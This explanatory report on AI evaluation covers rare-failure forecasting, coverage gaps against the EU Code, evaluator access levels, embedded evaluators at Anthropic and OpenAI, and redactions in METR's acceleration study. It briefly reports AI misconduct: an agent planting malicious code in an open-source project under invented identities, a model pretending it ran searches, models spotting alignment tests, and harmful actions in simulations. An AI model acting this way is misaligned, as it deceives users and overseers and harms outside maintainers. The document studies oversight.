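Other researchers have tried to forecast how often a known failure will occur, even when it is too rare to appear in an ordinary test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) starts by measuring the probability that each prompt will produce a harmful answer. A prompt that the model refuses 9,999 times out of 10,000 looks safe in a single trial, but it can still produce a harmful answer.

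The researchers found that the highest probabilities rise in a regular way as the number of prompts grows. They convert each probability p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

and fit a straight line between the ten highest scores and the logarithm of how rare such prompts are. They then extend the line to a larger number of prompts. Suppose the most dangerous prompt in 100 works 0.01% of the time, and the most dangerous in 1,000 works 0.1% of the time. Extending the line gives about 2% for the most dangerous prompt in 100,000.

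Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models, using requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. The forecast and test prompts came from the same source, and nobody adapted them after seeing the model's answers. A determined attacker would adapt their prompts, so the forecasts could understate the risk.

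*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates how often a model gives harmful answers by sampling from a less safe version of it. The researchers alter the model's internal activity so that harmful answers become more common, then weight each sampled answer by how likely the original model was to produce it. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. By the rule of three, bounding such a rate with ordinary sampling would take about 30,000 answers with no harmful ones among them. However, evaluators need access to the model's internals to use this method, and each estimate applies to only one prompt.

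OpenAI has checked forecasts against what happened after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took users' conversations with an earlier model and removed identifying details. They then had the new model write the next reply and measured how often it misbehaved in each of 20 ways.

The forecasts were usually within a factor of two to five of the real rates, but one for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases of "calculator hacking" per 100,000 conversations, and the real figure was 35.2. In this behaviour, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. They attributed the error mainly to differences between the simulation and the live product. Overall, the GPT-5.4 forecasts were no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same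 as for the previous model, although they were better for most of the behaviours whose rates changed substantially.

Outside evaluators can use a version of this method without OpenAI's private data. Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The typical error rose from a factor of about 1.8 to about 2.4, but the estimates were still accurate enough to distinguish a common failure from a rare one. The researchers did not test whether public conversations work as well for other companies' models or for agents that carry out long tasks.

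Simulations are still likely to miss very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million. Oversampling risky conversations and correcting for the bias could help, but old conversations may not contain the situations in which a new model's tools or abilities would cause harm.

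## Hazards and conditions that no evaluator covers

The methods for estimating missed failures work only for hazards that somebody looked for. A set of reports may have no results for a particular hazard, model version or way of using the model. Such a coverage gap can arise for four reasons, and each needs a different remedy.

Sometimes no evaluator has the job of testing for a hazard. The EU's July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. According to *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025), the Code acknowledges risks to fundamental rights but specifies only four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. It covers fundamental rights only to a limited extent, under manipulation. A developer could therefore commission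 outside tests for all four and none for, say, the use of its model to monitor political opponents.

For other hazards, evaluators are willing to test but may lack a valid method. In a November 2026 study in METR's *Notes*, Girit, Hariharan and Shor had AI agents explore 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two apart, often because the environment looked fake or the task looked like a trap. Good behaviour in an alignment test is therefore weaker evidence of alignment. However, the study did not compare alignment tests with real use, so it doesn't show how well models can tell a test from real work.

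A good test may also exist but not have been run on the version in question. METR warns that it may measure a model's time horizon long after release, or not at all, because its capacity is limited. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks in January, it re-estimated time horizons for only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the others were no longer public, and some were too far behind to affect the trend.

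Finally, readers may be unable to see the results of an evaluator's work. METR reported on 5 November 2026 that AI development at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, but Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

Different reasons for a gap in coverage call for different remedies. More funding would help METR measure more models, but it would not give an evaluator access to a model that the developer withholds. A new testing method would not help if nobody is responsible for testing the hazard. Often a system card has no result for a hazard, and the reader can't tell why or which remedy to ask for.

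### Claude Mythos 5.1

The Financial Times reported that Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without first giving UK AISI access. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* adds that comparable American organisations had access, and that this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch. TNW had not independently verified the FT's report. Anthropic had given no public reason by 10 September.

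Anthropic may have withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI because it offers the model only to selected American organisations, given the model's ability to do sensitive cybersecurity and biology research. But UK AISI tested Mythos 5 despite a similar restriction (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). British officials feared that American companies were becoming more protectionist. A Cabinet Office spokesperson told ITPro that the institute was still working closely with Anthropic and had tested GPT-6 Astra the week before (*Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). It is hard to tell from one case whether Anthropic has changed its policy or made an exception.

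The missing tests matter because UK AISI had found that the previous model took unauthorised actions. In tests with internet access and without the developers' cyber safeguards, it recorded 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In one case, an agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it.

In Anthropic's own simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic cautioned that the test does not predict real-world behaviour. For Astra, OpenAI's and UK AISI's tests had opposite results on whether the new model behaved better than the old one, so a developer's result is a poor substitute for UK AISI's.

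Claude Fable 5.1 is publicly available and has the same underlying model as Mythos 5.1. UK AISI could test Fable, but Fable blocks some of the sensitive work that Mythos allows, so the tests would not show how well the underlying model can do that work.

The institute could still test Mythos 5.1 later, but its findings could no longer change the safeguards before launch. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that both institutes had earlier tested several versions of the company's jailbreak filters before release, and that the weaknesses they found helped the company improve the filters. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had a similar gap in its testing. It began testing Mythos 5 in September, after Mythos 5.1 had come out, and did not have access to the newer model.

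Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, called Anthropic's decision a "worrying precedent" and said that UK AISI has more overall capacity than its American counterpart. If he is right, American tests may not fully replace the British ones, even where they cover the same hazards.

### Measuring coverage against the EU Code

In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) tried to count how many existing tests address the risks in the EU Code. They reviewed public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google to find the question sets these companies used most, chose five of them, and added Humanity's Last Exam, for a total of 194,955 questions. An AI judge matched each question to the capabilities and propensities in the Code, and the researchers checked its judgements against human experts' labels for a sample of 597 questions.

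On average, 61.6% of the relevant questions in a set were about the tendency to hallucinate (present false information as fact), and 31.2% were about unreliable performance. None were about evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development.

The study's count of zero shows that a developer can't cover the Code's risks with popular question sets alone, but it doesn't show that nobody tests for self-replication. Two sets, a general-knowledge exam called MMLU and a test of social bias called BBQ, supplied 89% of the questions. Prandi and colleagues left out sets that measure only coding or mathematical skill. They also left out SecureBio's tests, although they found that OpenAI and Anthropic used them. Specialist evaluators such as METR and Apollo usually test for loss of control by giving a model tasks to carry out, not by asking exam questions.

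The number of questions is also a poor measure of their quality. Almost any factual question can count as a test for hallucination, which may explain part of that category's large share. A reader would learn more about self-replication from one realistic test of whether a model can copy itself to another computer than from thousands of exam questions.

*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (September 2026) describes a more recent project, in which researchers started from the Code's four specified risks and looked for tests to match. Their public dashboard covers the four risks with 19 public benchmarks. The legal categories are broad and a benchmark usually measures one narrow behaviour, so the researchers linked each benchmark to particular harms and each harm to one of the four risks.

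The dashboard is evidence that public tests relevant to all four risks now exist. But its creators chose the 19 benchmarks they thought gave the clearest evidence, so that number does not measure how completely the risks have been covered. The dashboard also combines results into an overall score for each risk. That score could look reassuring if a model does well on five harms linked to loss of control and nobody has tested a sixth. Readers need to check which harms have no benchmark before using the score.

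### Versions, stages of use and groups of agents

Even a hazard with many tests has gaps in coverage, because each test covers only some of the conditions in which people use the model. Suppose a reader cares about 5 hazards, 3 versions of a model, 2 safeguard settings, use inside and outside the company, single agents and groups of agents, and 10 languages. That makes 1,200 combinations. No group of evaluators could test them all, so the reader has to use threat models to decide which ones matter.

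The strongest version of a model may be unreleased. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic before their November report. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, they saw test scores for three internal models that were better than any public model. Outside tests of Anthropic's public models could not show how dangerous these three were.

Staff may also use a model widely before outside tests are complete. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review of Claude Mythos Preview before its staff could use the model more widely as an agent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Anthropic acknowledged the most concerning behaviours emerged only later, during monitored internal use. The company had found it hard to test long-running work on a network in such a short time. The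 Institute concludes that developers should rely more on gradual deployment and live monitoring than on tests beforehand. This would find problems that a short test misses, but only after staff had given the model some real access.

Models also change after release. According to thezvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI had released Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2 by late November, less than three months after GPT-6 Astra. The outside tests of Astra in September probably still indicate the minimum the newer version can do, because updates seldom remove abilities. They are a worse guide to its safeguards and propensities, which an update can improve or worsen. Evaluators can repeat safeguard tests after launch. The British and American institutes found weaknesses in Anthropic's filters before and after deployment, and the company kept giving them access to newer versions.

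Tests of groups of agents are less common than tests of single agents. The Code's list of propensities includes collusion and conflict between AI systems. Yet Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's acknowledgement that none of the tasks behind its original time horizons involved other autonomous agents. Astra had helper agents when it attacked a browser for OpenAI, but the aim was to see whether the attack would work. A test for collusion would need to give agents a reason to help one another break a rule and then measure how often they did.

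Evaluators can easily overlook the language of a request. A model that refuses dangerous requests in English may answer them in Yoruba if its safety training included few Yoruba examples. The filters around the model may have the same weakness, so they need separate tests. Evaluators who publish a refusal rate should name the languages they tested, so that readers don't apply the result to other languages.

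### Gradual harm to society

Some harms build up through millions of ordinary uses, with no single failure that a red team could find. Suppose employers use a model to screen job applications, and its rate of wrongful rejections is 1 percentage point higher for women than for men. Over 10 million applications from women, that would mean about 100,000 extra wrongful rejections.

A small test would miss this. If the model rejects about half of all applicants and an evaluator tests it with 300 applications from each group, the standard error of the difference in rejection rates is about 4 percentage points. The evaluator would need about 39,000 applications per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point difference.

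Even a test that large would cover only the model's own decisions. The harm also depends on how many employers use the model, whether they check its choices and whether rejected applicants can go elsewhere. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl note in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that societal effects are harder to evaluate than answers to standard questions, partly because people need time to work AI into what they do. An evaluator can't observe these effects before release, so someone has to collect data from employers, schools or hospitals afterwards. An evaluator whose contract ends at launch is unlikely to do so.

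### How developers compare

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared outside testing at eight developers. The models it covered are now well out of date, so the comparison is more useful for showing how widely practice varied than for judging current products.

| Developer and model | Outside evaluators | Hazards tested | Finished before broad internal use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AISI and Apollo | Misalignment, such as scheming and self-preservation | Not stated |
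| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Nine named organisations | Biology, chemistry, cyberattack, autonomy, deception, jailbreaks, psychosocial harm | No |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not named | CBRN, cyberattack, autonomy, societal risk | Not stated |
| xAI, Grok 4 | Not named | Not stated | Yes |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | A Chinese government research academy | General safety, scheming, situational awareness, cyberattack | Yes |
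| Meta, Llama 4 | None mentioned | None mentioned | Not stated |
| DeepSeek, R1 | None mentioned | None mentioned | Not stated |
| Alibaba Cloud, Qwen3-Max | None mentioned | None mentioned | Not stated |

OpenAI listed the most evaluators, but none of its outside testers had continuous access for more than three weeks, while xAI reported giving at least one evaluator more than five. OpenAI's testers also finished after staff were already using GPT-5 widely. However, xAI named no evaluators and no hazards, so readers have no outside report to look up.

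Only Google DeepMind listed societal risk among the areas for outside testing. The company did not say which organisation tested for it.

A company marked "None mentioned" may still have had outside tests, since much of the information came from companies' survey answers, which may be incomplete. Anthropic's row also gives an incomplete picture of the company, since it omits the two government institutes' work on filters for earlier Claude models.

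The EU Code would require more consistent testing from the companies that sign it. Signatories must use qualified independent evaluators and give them enough access, information, time and other resources. A developer is exempt if it has shown that its model is comparably safe to an existing one, or if it can't find an evaluator after reasonable efforts. The second exemption could leave gaps in the areas with the fewest specialists.

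### When a test becomes too easy

A test becomes less informative when models can do nearly everything in it, a problem called saturation. METR's time horizon is especially sensitive to saturation because estimating it requires some tasks that the model usually fails. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, which solved some of METR's hardest tasks. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours.

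The curve that METR fits to a model's success rates shows why the upper end is so uncertain. Suppose the longest tasks in a test take a person 16 hours and a model solves 80% of them. The 50% horizon, the task length at which the model is expected to succeed half the time, must then be longer than 16 hours, and its value depends on β, the steepness of the curve. The horizon is 32 hours if β is 2, 64 hours if β is 1, and 256 hours if β is 0.5. Finding out which is right would require results on tasks longer than 16 hours, and the test has none.

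METR expanded its tests from 170 tasks to 228 in January. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November 2026, is a further update that covers public models and abilities relevant to AI research. Some of the new tasks are more open-ended, and some would take people far longer than the old ones, by METR's estimate. The method needs tasks that models fail, and longer tasks provide them again, but the results then depend on accurate estimates of human time. If METR's estimates were double the true human time for every task, the horizon would also be twice as long as it should be.

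Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review's coverage, reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially but that models did worse on tasks requiring judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the move towards more creative tests but said much more work was needed.

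These results matter for AI research because a researcher has to decide what is worth testing as well as write the code. But they come from only two tasks, and another group of researchers might have scored the designs differently, since opinions can differ about what makes an evaluation useful.

Benchmark results can be checked against records of real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that runs finished models.

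Fitting METR's curve to the two October figures, with the midpoint of each range taken on a logarithmic scale, gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours, much shorter than the 12 hours METR estimated for Opus 4.6, a model from February. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from such data that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. He thinks tests with automatic scoring favour clear-cut tasks over messy ones.

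The gap is large enough to take seriously, but the two horizons measure different things. OpenAI's tasks came from its own research, and the company estimated both their length and the agents' success. A fit to two points is also very rough. The evidence supports Naam's conclusion better for OpenAI's internal projects than for AI work in general.

Researchers can also measure progress most reliably in only a few fields. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three measures, all focused on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Nobody yet has an equally good measure for work in which success takes months to confirm, such as choosing a research direction. METR also noted that few of its original tasks required a model to use limited resources well or penalized mistakes.

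### A grid for finding gaps

A reader can find the gaps in a set of reports by drawing a grid, with hazards as rows and conditions of use as columns. For example, a hypothetical model has five reports. Three teams tested a late version with its filters off, one for biology, one for hacking and one for deception. A government team tried to get help with biology from the released product. A fifth team reviewed how the developer's staff had used the model before release, but the developer withheld the team's findings on hacking and deception.

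| Hazard | Late version, filters off | Released product, filters on | Staff use before release | Many agents together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Tested | Tested | No evaluator | No evaluator |
| Cyberattack | Tested | Not run | Not published | Not run |
| Deception | Tested, but the model suspected a test | Not run | Not published | No valid test |
| Bias in hiring | No evaluator | No evaluator | Does not apply | Does not apply |

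The reader should mark a cell "tested" only if an evaluator tried that exact combination of hazard and condition. The mark doesn't mean that the risk is low. If the reports don't explain why a result is missing, the reader should write "unknown" and ask the developer. A reader worried about attackers who work in Russian would add a column for Russian.

Each label suggests a next step. The security team already has its hacking tests and could run them on the released product within weeks. The developer could let an independent reviewer read the withheld findings in full and publish a statement on whether the conclusions hold. A test for deception among many agents would take new research, and until it exists, the developer could limit how many copies of the model run together and what they can access.

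## How access, redaction and funding shape what readers see

A developer can limit an outside report by restricting what the evaluator may examine and by removing evidence from the public version. Funding can also affect the report if the evaluator depends financially on the company it is judging. Readers usually see only the finished report, so they need to find out what terms the evaluator worked under before deciding how much to rely on it.

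### Three levels of access

The EU Code of Practice asks developers to give evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposed three levels, which combine access to the model with information about it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | Suggested use |
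|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Prompts and answers, sometimes with visible reasoning or with filters off | Minimal, such as a list of safeguards and brief statements about internal tests | A minor update, or a new model with low systemic risk |
| AL2, "grey-box" | Also the probability of each next token, some internal activity, and training on the evaluator's own data | Substantial, such as the methods and sample sizes of internal tests | A release with a significant jump in capability |
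| AL3, "white-box" | Full internal activity, training towards the evaluator's own objective, and direct tests of the filters | Comprehensive, such as full internal test reports and red-team transcripts | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the evaluation |

AL1 is enough to support a claim that a model can do something dangerous or that a jailbreak works. It gives much weaker support to a null result, because the evaluator can try only a tiny share of the possible prompts.

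A null result at AL2 is stronger evidence. An evaluator who can train the model on examples of a dangerous task can check for abilities that ordinary prompts didn't bring out. Token probabilities also make rare answers easier to measure. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of answering "yes" to a question it should answer "no". An evaluator who sees only the answers would need about 30,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one "yes". An evaluator with token probabilities can read the probability of a "yes" after one attempt.

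AL3 best suits claims about what a model might be hiding. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which attacks on a model's internals uncovered dangerous capabilities that prompting had missed. White-box access allows more methods but doesn't guarantee a correct answer, as the weaker results of the internal tools in AuditBench showed.

An evaluator needs the developer's information most when checking the developer's claims. OpenAI once assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. An evaluator at AL1 can repeat such an assurance but can't verify it, whereas one at AL3 could read the internal reports.

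OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra describes mostly black-box access for outside evaluators, including access to a version trained not to refuse and to the model's visible reasoning. The four private red-teaming firms had one grey-box feature, an interface that showed which safeguard had blocked a request. The null results on Astra therefore come mostly from black-box testing, which is the weakest kind of access for supporting a null result.

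Charnock and colleagues treat time separately. Under the EU Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but Apollo and UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. With three weeks or less, evaluators usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones, so deep access may go unused. During a long evaluation, however, the developer may change the model so much that the results no longer describe the released version.

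Deeper access also carries security risks. An evaluator could work out a model's size from its token probabilities, or leak details of its filters to attackers. Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage these risks with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts, records of who opened which files, and on-site document rooms.

### Anthropic's and OpenAI's embedded evaluators

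The three levels concern tests of a model's capabilities. An embedded evaluator can also study incidents, monitoring systems and how staff use unreleased models, so the terms of access have to cover people and documents as well.

Anthropic and OpenAI negotiated such terms in the autumn of 2026. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. On 14 October, METR proposed that developers allow private staff interviews, timely publication, and openness about redactions and access limits. Anthropic announced its terms the next day in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms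 that OpenAI and Apollo published.

| Point | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | METR assesses risks, incidents and company practices; SecureBio reviews one chapter of a risk report | Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire each study an agreed part of alignment, monitoring or training |
| People and time | Six METR staff; length not stated | Six Apollo staff for four months; not stated for the others |
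| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information with METR | Apollo can talk freely only to approved staff, but can ask for others |
| Internal tools | METR has company laptops, office space and about the same systems as Anthropic's risk teams | Selected models, code, data and monitoring records; no access to Slack, the staff messaging system, according to a critic |
| Publication | METR needs no approval; SecureBio does | Apollo will publish two reports; Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's researchers but will publish some findings |
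| Redaction | Narrow categories only; METR can dispute redactions publicly | Confidential information, including evidence; Apollo can explain the effect on its conclusions |
| Payment and conflicts | METR takes no payment; evaluators should hold no Anthropic equity | METR takes no payment; not stated for the others |

Even within Anthropic's programme, which will have three tiers, "embedded evaluators" have very different rights. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. METR is the only evaluator so far in the highest tier, which adds access close to an employee's. METR still cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*,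 which relays a TechCrunch report, lists these three types of information among those Anthropic can redact.

OpenAI's programme starts from questions about particular systems. Apollo will examine four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests don't draw out subversion, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did. METR can set its own priorities within one large training run, but the run and the kinds of access are fixed in advance. Even if METR did its work perfectly, it could miss a serious problem in a different run.

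The two programmes differ most in staff contact. Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that a monitor failed for a week. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, for example from the monitor's records. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, so readers would know that something was missing but not what the engineer had said. OpenAI can also restrict Apollo's access for security, technical or intellectual-property reasons, according to the-geek.ru's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж*.

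### What the companies and their critics say

Anthropic says it wants public accountability for its decisions but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Its solution is to let evaluators see the information and publish their evidence and reasoned conclusions. The company compares this to banking supervision, where regulators place permanent examiners inside the largest banks. Those examiners answer to a regulator, but Anthropic chose METR and set the terms.

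OpenAI gave similar reasons in a blog post quoted by ITPro. It said access to internal resources would help evaluators find failures the company had not anticipated, and that the assessments would support its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that six companies signed in September.

Critics accept that outside access is useful but say OpenAI has offered less than it promised. In September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said evaluators would get "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators' scopes were very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. She considers interviews important because staff can point out an evaluator's blind spots. She also objected that no evaluator could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

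OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also pointed to the procedures for contacting other staff and for confirming what evaluators learn informally. Mowshowitz thinks that OpenAI chose credible partners and that the agreements are valuable, but he agrees that they fall short of Altman's pledge.

The missing Slack access matters more for some questions than for others. Apollo can use training checkpoints and monitoring data to test whether a model's reasoning would reveal subversion, but it would need messages or interviews to find out whether managers had ignored a warning about that model. OpenAI's first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, so they are better suited to judging its models than its management.

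Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs criticized Anthropic's arrangement in *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, telling Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects METR's staff to spend most of their capacity keeping up with internal documents and to leave some important material unread. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security welcomed the arrangement as the kind of oversight people had been asking for.

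Krell's objection applies most strongly to broad conclusions. METR's six people at Anthropic may cover risks, incidents and practices across the whole company, while Apollo's six at OpenAI have four months to assess a defined set of claims. The size of METR's team wouldn't weaken a finding of a serious problem, but if METR finds none, readers would need to know which teams, systems and periods it examined.

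### Funding and independence

METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Developers do give it access and free tokens, which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. Refusing payment removes one reason to please developers, but METR still depends on them for access to unreleased models.

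There is some evidence that this dependence hasn't silenced METR. In a review published on 8 May, METR (2026) judged that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR criticised a staff survey for its small sample and coarse questions, and said the company's argument did not account for the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before AI fully automated it. Anthropic still gave METR wider access later in the year. One published criticism is not enough to predict how other evaluators would behave, especially those that rely on fees.

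Anthropic says its evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. That standard is easier to apply to a charity that takes no fees than to a commercial firm such as Accenture. Readers judging a commercial evaluator would need to know its fee, whether payment depends on the result, and how much other business the firm does with the developer.

Commercial ties can also form without a fee. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He thinks Goodfire's work for OpenAI resembles a contractor's, since the main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Goodfire's refusal suggests that it values its independence, but readers of its findings should still know that the company it is assessing has considered buying it.

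Reuters reports that experts have a broader concern, which is that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. A developer could favour sympathetic evaluators without influencing anyone's conclusions. Banning evaluators from holding equity in the developer, or having them refuse its fees, would not prevent this. A regulator or an industry fund could assign evaluators instead, but they would still need the developer's cooperation to get useful access.

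### METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic

METR's most detailed published work from inside a developer is its 5 November assessment of how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. METR's staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people. Anthropic had agreed to the project before it announced its embedded evaluators, and the terms were different.

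Anthropic gave METR far more access than an evaluator needs for a capability test. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what it received, which includes test scores for unreleased models, records of computing power used in training, headcount, staff surveys, the amount of code staff wrote and spending on AI agents. METR also interviewed staff about 15 times. Anthropic excluded particularly sensitive topics from the interviews and withheld some data in a few cases.

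METR based its main estimate on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. It found that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), or about two years of progress at the old pace in one year.

Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR said this figure might be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

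Outsiders could not have produced METR's estimate from released models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR saw results for three unreleased models that had finished training between July and October. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7 times, and newer internal models raised METR's estimate to 1.9. Mowshowitz says that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate.

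METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration in Anthropic's model improvement. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but stressed that this figure was very uncertain. If the rate of improvement has doubled, a simple reading is that Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's contribution.

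Anthropic's staff reported much larger gains. In informal Slack polls, users of the best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and individual gains don't translate directly into company-wide ones. For example, if researchers spent half of a project's time writing code and the other half waiting for experiments, making only the coding 12 times as fast would make the whole project about 1.8 times as fast. A large gain for individual researchers is therefore compatible with METR's estimate for the company.

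METR listed reasons why the estimate could be wrong in either direction. AECI covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may overstate progress on other tasks. Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look more exceptional. But further automation could speed up progress more than the estimate implies. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times and was not confident in that conclusion.

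METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version had a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was accurate, but a reader could have taken it to mean 1.3. METR could identify this problem only because it had access to the private version.

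### The redactions

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's overall conclusions about risk depended on redacted material, and METR could publish those conclusions and disclose that dependence. A German translation of the report in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* describes a table listing the key evidence METR could and could not discuss.

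Such a statement, called a redaction statement, can greatly change how a report should be read. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Readers who trust METR can therefore take the published reasoning as largely complete, except in the acceleration assessment, where they know that missing evidence influenced the conclusions.

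A report can leave out evidence even when nothing is redacted. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR found no specific redactions that Anthropic had asked it to comment on, but Anthropic's report relied substantially on internal tests and a survey that the company had only summarised. METR did not review whether leaving out the underlying data was appropriate.

The terms were tighter in a pilot review of OpenAI's internal monitoring, which METR and Redwood Research carried out in July and August. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page private report and the public only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so. Readers of a summary published on those terms can't tell whether it omits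 something important.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that a detailed account of what was driving the acceleration would be commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that concern METR. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision but said the company was still weighing it.

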